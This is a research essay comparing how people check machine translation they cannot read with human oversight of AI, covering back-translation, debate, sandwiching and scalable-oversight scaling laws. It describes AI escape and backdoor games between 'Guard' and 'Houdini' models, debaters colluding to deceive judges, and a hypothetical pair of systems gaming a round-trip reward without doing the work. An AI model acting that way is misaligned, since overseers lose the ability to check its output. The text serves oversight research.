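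Zouhar and colleagues add that responsibility differs too. An inbound reader knows that software produced the text and has to interpret it carefully, whereas an outbound sender has to make sure that somebody else will understand her correctly. So the person who knows the meaning also has to convey it in a language she can't read.

### The four outcomes of back-translation

Back-translation lets the sender use what she knows, but it adds a second translation step, which can also go wrong.

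One of the machinery manuals that Oksanen studied says that used oil must be collected and disposed of. The table shows what can happen to the word "must", using made-up figures to illustrate how the check works. In this example, 10% of translations are wrong, and 70% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones look wrong after back-translation.

| Outcome | The translation means | The back-translation reads | The sender sees | Out of 1,000 sentences |
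|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | must | must | A match | 765 |
| Forward error exposed | should | should | A mismatch | 70 |
| False alarm | must | should | A mismatch | 135 |
| Forward error repaired on the way back | should | must | A match | 30 |

The sender sees 795 matches, and 30 of those translations are wrong, so a match lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 3.8%. She sees 205 mismatches, and 70 of those translations are wrong, so a mismatch raises the chance to 34%. Most mismatches are false alarms, but they still help her choose which translations to check.

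In general, suppose a share *p* of translations is wrong, a share *e* of the wrong ones looks wrong after back-translation, and a share *f* of the correct ones does. The chance of an error after a match is

*p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

This is lower than *p* only if *e* is greater than *f*, so the check helps only if wrong translations are more likely than correct ones to look wrong.

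If translating the message back into the sender's language repairs every error, a translation that comes back matching her original has an 11.6% chance of containing an error, slightly higher than before she checked. Every mismatch is then a false alarm, so if she discards the mismatches, she discards only good translations.

She could also have a second system translate the text back. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the chance that the translation is wrong after two matches is only 1.4%, although 28% of correct translations will fail at least one comparison. But two systems that have both learned what a text normally says may well repair the same errors when translating back, so their mistakes may not be independent.

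Systems differ in how often the return step repairs an error. Where a translation had weakened "must" to "should" or "may", Oksanen's small model restored "must" in 3% of cases before it was trained on the manufacturer's manuals and in 62% afterwards. The trained model did this with the oil sentence, translating the Estonian "should" back into English as "must".

The next table puts Oksanen's measurements into the formula, again with 10% of translations wrong. It counts a garbled back-translation as a mismatch.

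| Return step | Errors that look wrong | Unaltered translations that look wrong | Chance of error after a match | Chance of error after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 70% | 15% | 3.8% | 34% |
| Oksanen's model before training | 97% | 24.1% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Oksanen's model after training | 38% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 19% |
| Repairs every error | 0% | 15% | 11.6% | 0% |

These figures are rough because some of the unaltered translations differed from the English. Still, after training, a match went from being strong evidence that the obligation had survived to being weak evidence.

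The training texts help explain the change. Where the English manual used a word of obligation such as "must", a faithful translation of the other language's version had no such word 40% of the time, often because that language uses a plain imperative. The trained model repaired more errors in passages that resembled its training texts than in new ones, so this check may be least reliable for a manufacturer's standard safety warnings.

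Researchers have long distrusted round-trip translation. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether it could predict the quality of a translation system or how well a particular text would translate, and found it poor at both. Oksanen's review of the research mentions the idiom "tit for tat", which can come back perfectly from a bad translation. Later researchers compared meaning instead of wording and found that round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems, but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. The scores might therefore help a company choose a translation system, but they are less useful to a sender who needs to know whether one sentence was translated correctly.

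### Back-translation against other aids

People may use a back-translation more effectively than an automatic score does, because they can ignore differences that don't matter. The most detailed test is the neighbour experiment in *Should I Share this Translation?*, where participants could either share a translation or send it to a bilingual for review. The analysis included the 72 of 73 participants who passed at least one attention check, with 18 for each kind of help. Everyone judged the same 20 sentences, half of them unsafe to share.

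The four kinds of help were:

- a back-translation by Google Translate
- a table of questions about the English sentence, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation
- a short written assessment by a language model
- highlights on the parts of the Spanish that a quality-estimation program considered wrong

| Help | Right decisions before help | Right decisions with help | Safe translations approved | Unsafe translations caught | Switched from right to wrong |
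|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |

The paper reports its gains in two units. The gains of 18.7% for back-translation, 16.1% for the table and 9.31% for the written assessment are relative to where each group started. In percentage points, they are 11.3, 10.6 and 5.9. The 8.32% average gain across all four groups is in percentage points. The highlights group improved by 5.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

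Users of the question-and-answer table made the best final decisions, but they were also the most accurate before they saw it. Back-translation produced a slightly larger gain, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The table depends on back-translation for half its answers, so if translating the text back repairs an error, neither method reveals it.

The last column shows what the paper calls over-reliance, which includes every switch from a right decision to a wrong one, even a switch from sharing a safe translation to sending it for review. Readers of the written assessment made 48 such switches in 360 decisions, compared with 26 for users of back-translation. Both groups switched to sharing an unsafe translation about equally often (17 and 16 times). Almost all of the difference came from switches to holding back a safe translation (31 and 10 times).

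This weakens the case for Lesson 4, that aids for comparison work better than verdicts. People who read the written assessment caught about as many unsafe translations as users of the question-and-answer table, and somewhat more than users of back-translation. Their overall accuracy was lower because they rejected more safe translations. Those extra rejections may be acceptable if a bad translation could do serious harm and a bilingual can review it.

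The highlights weren't a fair test of verdicts either, because they marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. The question-and-answer table was partly a verdict, since it showed matching answers in orange and different ones in blue.

Half the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than most users would encounter. If only 10% were unsafe and people approved safe and unsafe translations at the same rates as in the experiment, 6.9% of the translations they approved without help would be unsafe. The aids would lower that share only to 5.0% with back-translation, 4.8% with the written assessment and 3.9% with the question-and-answer table.

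The researchers chose sentences whose right answer was fairly clear. Five bilinguals had labelled 40 translations as safe or unsafe, with only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The 20 sentences in the experiment were among those they agreed on most. The errors were artificial changes to human translations, and nine of the ten unsafe translations contained a critical error. Using artificial errors may favour back-translation. A system that pairs an English word with the wrong Spanish one might make the same pairing on the way back, undoing its own mistake. There is no particular reason to expect it to undo a mistake that someone else introduced.

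### Doctors and their patients' instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favourable result with real errors from Google Translate. In the study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Bilingual physicians had found 13 of the translations inadequate. The 65 physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, then decided again with either a back-translation from Google Translate or a quality label saying that the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

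The study scored decisions by confidence, so that a confident mistake cost more than a hesitant one. On a scale from −100 to 100, the physicians with quality labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6. Those with back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a significant change. But back-translation did far better on some of the most dangerous sentences:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
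|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis with changes to three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels were too high. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, the program gave only two its lowest label. Physicians saw another two labeled as fully consistent with the English.

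High scores on dangerous sentences alone don't show good judgement, because a physician who rejected every translation would get all the dangerous ones right. The back-translation group seems to have leaned toward rejecting translations, since it did better than the label group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones.

Which aid is better therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Earlier research that Mehandru and colleagues cite found that 8% of sentences in Google Translate's Chinese versions of such instructions could cause clinically significant harm. With one sentence in twelve at stake, a hospital with a translator on call might prefer the more suspicious physicians. A hospital without one might find that they had withheld many useful instructions. (In the study, rejecting a translation cost little, as the physicians were told to assume that an interpreter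 had already gone through the instructions with the patient.)

The physicians most wanted a simple indication of whether a translation was correct. Those who used the quality-estimation system trusted it more than those in the other group trusted Google Translate.

### Confidence without better translations

The study by Zouhar and colleagues tested whether back-translation helps people produce a better translation. In it, 52 English speakers saw screenshots of web forms containing a request, such as a note to a hotel, and had to convey the request in Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English as often as they liked. The software sometimes provided a back-translation, highlights on words that might cause trouble, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these.

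Back-translation raised people's confidence in the result by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the translations stayed between 4.12 and 4.26 out of 5 with every combination of aids.

Greater confidence can be justified even when the translation stays the same. In the earlier illustration, a match should raise the sender's confidence from 90% to 96%. But her confidence should then be higher for good translations than for bad ones, and in this study the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Most of the translations were good, which makes a correlation hard to detect, but people's confidence was still a very poor guide to which ones were bad.

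The records of people's rewording suggest why their effort didn't help. When back-translation was their only aid, their final wording was translated more faithfully than their earlier attempts, by 0.33 points, but it had also moved 0.24 points away from the original request. People had found sentences that were easier to translate but said something slightly different. Zouhar and colleagues think their annotators may have been too strict about harmless rewording. Even so, a sender who rewords a sentence to get a better translation can lose part of her meaning.

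### Two groups who each know half

Knowing the intended meaning is more useful when someone else can read the output. In *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users*, Hu, Bederson and Resnik (2010) built a process in which people who each speak only one language translate together, with machine translation between them. Chang Hu's later dissertation, *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation*, describes the general version, with one crowd for each language.

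Suppose the software turns a sentence from an English story into Spanish that makes no sense. A Spanish reader can spot the error, which an English reader can't, and rewrite the sentence by guessing what it should say. The English reader can then look at a translation of the new sentence and object if the guess changed the story, which the Spanish reader has no way to tell.

Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) put this into practice with a system called MonoTrans2, which they used to translate children's books. Two bilinguals rated the results, and both gave full marks for fluency and adequacy to 10% of Google Translate's sentences and 68% of MonoTrans2's. According to a University of Maryland notice for the dissertation's defence, such systems did better than monolingual people who edited machine translations on their own, which suggests that the exchange between the groups matters. *The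 Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to emergency text messages in Haitian Creole.

Google Translate was much weaker in 2011, so it left more to repair than it would now. The principle could still apply to AI oversight wherever one person knows what the work is for and another can read it, as with a hospital manager and a programmer. With a superhuman system, nobody may be able to read the output. The evaluation of MonoTrans2 also needed bilinguals, so it doesn't show how two such groups could find out that they had both misunderstood.

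### A program with a known purpose

Someone who knows what a program should do but can't read code is in much the same position as an outbound sender. Suppose a club treasurer asks an AI system for a program that divides bills among members. She knows that three people sharing a $90 bill owe $30 each, so she can run the program on that bill and check the result.

Running a program is a better check than reading a back-translation because the computer runs the code as written, without repairing mistakes to fit the user's expectations. But the user's tests cover only the cases she thinks of, and a program that correctly splits $90 among three people might lose a cent when splitting $100.

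She could also ask another AI system to describe the code in English, which is a kind of back-translation. If the program contains a function called "split evenly" that rounds every share down, the second system might rely on the name and tell her that the function splits bills evenly. Like the trained back-translator, it would have reported the probable intended meaning.

Her intention may also be incomplete. She may never have thought about who pays the odd cent, or whether a member who leaves in June owes anything for July. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) describes a system meant to settle such questions before an AI starts work. It breaks a request for a website into a tree of smaller topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care. The system uses her answers to decide what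 to ask next, then writes a detailed list of requirements for the site.

To test the method, the researchers took 37 requirements documents based on real websites and treated each as what an imaginary user wanted. They then measured how many of those requirements appeared in the document that the system produced:

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
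|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% relative improvement over ordinary conversation with Gemini, or 19.5 points. But ordinary conversation with Gemini did worse than asking nothing, and the gain over asking nothing is 9 points. For Claude, that gain is only about 2 points.

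A language model also simulated most of the users. It had the full requirements document, and so a more complete account of the intended meaning than most people have. One hired non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the documents matched the intended requirements better as the questions went on.

In translation terms, this improves the source text but leaves the target unchecked. It would get the treasurer to decide about the odd cent, but she still wouldn't know whether the code follows her decision. Zhou and colleagues found that websites built from the better documents met more of the requirements, but left the supervision of code to future work. They also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal, and they say they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

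They also trained the questioning model to avoid questions that users said they didn't care about. This slightly improved the documents, from 52.7% to 53.6% of requirements met in one test. This training could also discourage questions whose importance users don't understand. For example, the treasurer might not care how the program stores members' bank details, even though poor storage could let somebody steal them.

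### A question with an unknown answer

Someone who asks an AI system for an unknown fact or a research result is more like the inbound reader. For example, a researcher who asks whether a new training method makes models better at mathematics knows what her question means but has no answer in mind to compare with the system's.

She can still use what she knows about the question. A second AI system could read the report without seeing her request and say which question it answers. If it names a different question, such as whether the method makes models faster, she has found a problem, but a match doesn't show that the answer is right. Her expectations about the answer are a poor substitute for knowing it, just as the tenant's are, because the most valuable research results are often surprising.

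In many real requests, the overseer doesn't know the answer but can check it against something she does know. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis knows some of the symptoms it has to explain. An engineer who asks for a lighter bridge design can calculate whether it would hold a given load. How much such a check helps depends on how many wrong answers would also pass it.

### When the message comes back without the work

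Developers might use back-translation to train AI systems. One group of systems could translate English into Korean and another could translate it back, and both would earn a reward if the result matched the original. For AI systems that act, a person might tell one system to build a bridge in a game world, have another report what it sees there, and reward both if the report matches the instruction.

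The two systems could earn that reward without building a bridge. The builder could put up a sign that repeats the instruction, and the reporter could read it out, so the instruction would come back perfectly. Translators could do the same by leaving the English unchanged, since an untranslated sentence survives the return trip better than any translation. In terms of the four outcomes, the reward favours pairs of systems that repair every error, and a match from such a pair gives the user no information.

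As with the German hotel reviews, training would favour the sign because it is easier to produce. It helps if the reporter never sees the instruction and isn't rewarded when the report matches it. It also helps to ask about results that only real work would produce, such as whether a cart can cross the river. The person could check a random few of these herself. The equivalent for a translation is to ask the Spanish-speaking neighbour what she would do after reading the notice.

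### What changes for the lessons

Lesson 4 depends most on the user knowing the intended meaning. The evidence that comparison helps comes from people who could read the original, so it supports giving comparison aids to overseers who can say in advance what the output should contain. It has little bearing on overseers who asked because they didn't know, and who may have to depend on verdicts. The museum visitors in Xiao and colleagues' study are closer to that position because they had an original they couldn't read.

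Back-translation also exposes senders to the problem in Lesson 1, that readers take fluent text for accurate text. A sender who can't read Spanish, and so can't be misled by how fluent it is, could still be misled by a fluent back-translation. An overseer who reads an AI system's summary of code runs the same risk.

The two decision experiments also complicate Lesson 5, that people confirm good output better than they catch bad output. Without help, the English speakers were too ready to share, approving 73% of the safe translations and 49% of the unsafe ones. With the written assessment, they were almost equally good at approving safe translations and rejecting unsafe ones. Back-translation seems to have made the physicians better at catching bad translations than at accepting good ones. The aid an overseer uses could therefore reverse the pattern.

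## The same lessons tested in experiments on AI oversight

Even if none of the four differences undermines a finding about translation users, it may not hold for people who oversee AI, so researchers have to test for the same effect in oversight itself. In most of their experiments, which resemble sandwiching, people or weaker AI models get help from a stronger model that is sometimes wrong. The researchers know the right answers, which limits the experiments to questions that humans can already answer.

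### Getting help from an unreliable model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, a conversation. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could ask anything they liked of an Anthropic language model that often made mistakes. The questions came from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, too long for participants to read in the five minutes they had per question.

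| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People helped by the model did better than they or the model did alone, though individuals still fell about 15 points short of experts. The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help and so hardly needed the model.

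Help also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, 84 of the combined vote's answers had 99% confidence, but only 81% of those were right. Much like translation users, some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise doubts about why the help worked. In *Confirmation bias*, they reanalysed the data and found that people who used the model on MMLU were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one turn. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because longer conversations may have been about harder questions. But if it is right,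 the advantage will disappear once a model knows everything its overseer knows. Similarly, a translation user with a little Spanish can correct the words she knows but has to trust the software on the others.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that most participants knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The model's answer was right exactly three times out of four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

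In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They estimated the probability of each answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimate. (The chatbot is GPT-3.5 in the paper's methods section but GPT-4 in its introduction.) Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Some also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model worked well when an AI imitated it, but the bonus made no significant difference.

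Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Talking to the chatbot multiplied their odds on the model's answer by roughly 2 when that answer was wrong and by about 4.5 when it was right.

The published figures also allow a rough test of Lesson 5, that people confirm good output better than they catch bad output. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, which makes 192 such cases. Participants answered 72 of these correctly, or 38%, compared with about 82% of the questions that the model got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies, so their own questioning overcame only about one in five of the model's wrong answers.

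The English speakers who judged Spanish translations without help showed a milder version of this pattern. Their rates for accepting good output and rejecting bad output averaged 62%, compared with 60% for the participants in Study 1, so the two groups were about equally good at telling good output from bad. Study 1's participants were more willing to accept output, which was reasonable given what they knew about the model's accuracy.

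Reading both arguments made people defer less. Their odds on the model's answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold rise for people who hadn't read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, they were also right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. Their probability estimates were less accurate, probably because the model was right three times out of four, so doubting it was usually a mistake.

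In Study 2, which gave people better conditions, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They all read GPT-4's answer and explanation first. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people, not randomly assigned, did the research without AI help.

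| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own answers | 75% | n/a |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People who saw its answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| People without AI help | 73% | 12 points |

Each person spent up to 16 hours on research, but their final answers were no more accurate than the ones they had started with. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The explanation for a wrong answer often contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the answer seem more likely to be right.

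Scores varied much more among the people without AI help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main groups, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to GPT-4 itself, as one would expect if they mostly followed its answers.

The research questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. In the first wave, participants who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% versus 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

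This result counts against Lesson 2, that people rely on output they doubt because they have no alternative. These participants had an alternative, and after using it they doubted the model less, so their over-reliance seems to have come from believing the model.

### Hearing both sides

Debate gives a judge two opposing arguments to compare, so it is the closest analogue in AI oversight to the comparison aids of Lesson 4. The usual alternative in experiments is "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

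*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger experiment. The study recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose the statement that seemed right, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

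Still, 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group had also started ten points below the consultancy group, before either had read any arguments, so some of its gain may have been a return to a more typical score. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's votes after the debate and giving more weight to confident voters. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

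Neither experiment shows that debate would have helped in Recchia and colleagues' studies. The consultants argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, so half of them defended the wrong one. A judge who believed them all would score 50%, but a judge who believes a model that picks its own answer can do much better. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they would by just reading a modern model's preferred answer.

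Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been chance. Human judges started much lower and had more room to improve. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

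In earlier work reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without this advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This may explain why results vary so much. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, but studies only domains where somebody can verify the answer. Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In one 2026 experiment, this made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Another experiment offered the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

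The best evidence on Lesson 1, that readers take fluent text for accurate text, comes from debates about detective stories. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use technical jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or an early claim that might influence how readers judged what followed. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

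Liu and colleagues did not vary fluency itself, and the longer speeches also contained an extra reason. Jargon was the closest to a purely superficial change. It shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, but the uncertainty ranged from 3.9 points in the opposite direction to 17.8 points in the same direction. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The study also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

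The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely to vote for it (48%, against 63% of the others). Spotting the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but they were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. The judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). That gap could reflect which stories were easier, because there were only four and each kept the same speaking order in every version.

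### When the gap in ability grows

A user who reads no Spanish already can't judge a machine translation into Spanish, so she loses little ability to oversee the system as it improves. An AI overseer, however, may be able to judge some of a system's work today and less of it next year. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap in ability between overseer and system affects oversight. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini" that was trying to escape oversight.

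They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a Guard's rating in a game is *G* and a Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should therefore win about one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, based on how it ranks against other chatbots. A lead in general ability can bring a larger or smaller lead in a particular game.

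Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the risks build up as they do in a long research task. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
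| Mafia | Find the one hostile player among six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger. Debate did best because more capable models made better judges but were no better at deceiving them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did, mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, though these were no harder to spot.

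Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. A superhuman system would presumably work on questions too hard for its overseer to answer. The games also used AI models throughout, so they provide little evidence about human habits such as trusting fluent text.

### What AI overseers have that translation users lack

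An AI laboratory can give its overseers training and time, but Study 2 suggests that time alone won't help much if they see the model's answer from the start. Choosing the right people might help more, provided some humans are good enough at the task. Both Bowman and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues found individuals who did better alone than nearly everyone else did with AI help.

Overseers can also question the system. Bowman and colleagues' participants recommended asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, and asking the model about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to expose contradictions. Recchia and colleagues gave this advice to everyone in Study 1, but participants still did worse than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues also warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a system that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

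Experiments can also set rival systems against each other. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a copy that alone held the right view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone dissenters corrected wrong views more often than they gave up right ones. Engels and colleagues say that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

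A weaker system might also help by criticising a stronger one instead of judging it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that solved only 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems criticised a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. The stronger model's score rose from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. Some of the benefit may come from having a second try. On instruction-following tasks with up to 16 attempts, the success rate rose from 77.8% to 90.8% with ordinary critiques, and still reached 88.0% with critiques chosen because they had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When Jin and colleagues used critiques for training, they kept only those that led to correct answers, which requires knowing the answers.

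Finally, overseers may be able to inspect a model's internals. None of these experiments let human judges do this, and the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their trained model did little better than guessing.

It is unclear how much laboratories use any of these methods. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that no frontier laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Laboratories may do more than they publish. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described his company as being at a stage where automatic reviews check the work and people manage only the exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. An overseer with no time to use these advantages may be no better off than a monolingual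 user of machine translation.

### The lessons side by side

Lesson 3, that experiencing the consequences of an error changes later reliance, has been tested the least. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had each person judge only one main debate, so neither team could measure whether people's reliance changed. Bowman and colleagues revealed the right answer after every question. Their participants said they had learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, which suggests that errors did change their reliance. But their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the questions to the second.

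| Lesson | Evidence from translation | Evidence from AI oversight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readers take fluent text for accurate text | Readers lost little trust after a fluent but misleading passage, and much more after a clumsy one | Rhetorical changes moved debate verdicts by 8.6 points, but nobody varied fluency alone | Partial |
| 2. People rely on output they doubt because they have no other way to proceed | Researchers proposed this reason but didn't measure it | People who could do their own research became more confident in the model's wrong answers | No direct test, and the closest evidence points the other way |
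| 3. Meeting the consequences of an error changes later reliance | People's willingness to reuse a translator was similar after harmful and harmless mistranslations | People said they had learned when to distrust a model, but their accuracy barely changed | Too little evidence on either side |
| 4. Aids that let people compare work better than aids that give a verdict | Back-translation improved decisions more than error highlights did, but a written assessment caught as many bad translations | Debate beat a consultant who was wrong half the time. Opposing arguments helped people catch a model's errors but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy | Partial |
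| 5. People confirm good output better than they catch bad output | Without help, people approved 73% of safe translations and rejected 51% of unsafe ones | In Study 1, people were right on about 82% of questions when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong | Yes, and the gap was wider |

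## How to design a translation experiment closer to superhuman oversight

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called her 2021 proposal sandwiching because the model sits between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Translation between English and French was one of her three examples. (The others were writing short programs and answering long questions in a field such as economics.)

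In the translation version, people fluent in both languages first train a model by giving it sample translations and rating its output. The researchers then look for a way to get equally good results with people who are fluent in one language and know little of the other, or none of it but have a dictionary. Cotra expected the solution to combine several kinds of help. Other models could explain unfamiliar terms, many people could each take part of the problem, and the researchers could learn to separate supervisors' good judgements from their mistakes. She also wanted the method not to rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, so that it would work for subjects other than French.

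At the end, the researchers compare the two results. Zhou and colleagues, who used sandwiching for software requirements, describe the measure as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned a similar gap into a score. They replaced the non-expert with a small AI model and trained a stronger model on its flawed answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the stronger model achieves:

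(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

On language tasks, GPT-4 taught by a model of about GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Experimenters can score an aid for translation users the same way. If people make the right decision 65% of the time alone and 75% with the aid, and bilinguals manage 95%, the aid has closed a third of the gap.

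All three of those percentages can be measured only because experts know the right answers, and an overseer of superhuman AI has no such experts. When nobody knows the answers, Cotra suggested, researchers could give the same help to experts and non-experts and check that the results no longer depend on who received it. But the two groups might also agree because the system had fooled both of them. Her main hope was that methods that work in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of working on systems slightly more capable than the experts, provided that the tools don't contain the experts' knowledge.

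### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have published a full run of Cotra's translation example with people as the supervisors, though parts of it have been published. The idea of having people translate from a language they don't know is older than her proposal. Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, had ten people who didn't know the source language work from machine translations and lists of alternative wordings. On average, they translated 35% of Arabic sentences and 28% of Chinese sentences correctly.

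A recent toy experiment, *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, tests oversight with a weaker model in place of human supervisors. A strong model works out the grammar of an invented language from examples and writes a short summary of it. The weaker model then uses the summary to translate new phrases or to judge whether a translation is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated with 93% accuracy but was much worse at writing summaries that helped the weaker model. A system can apparently be good at a task without being good at helping someone else check it.

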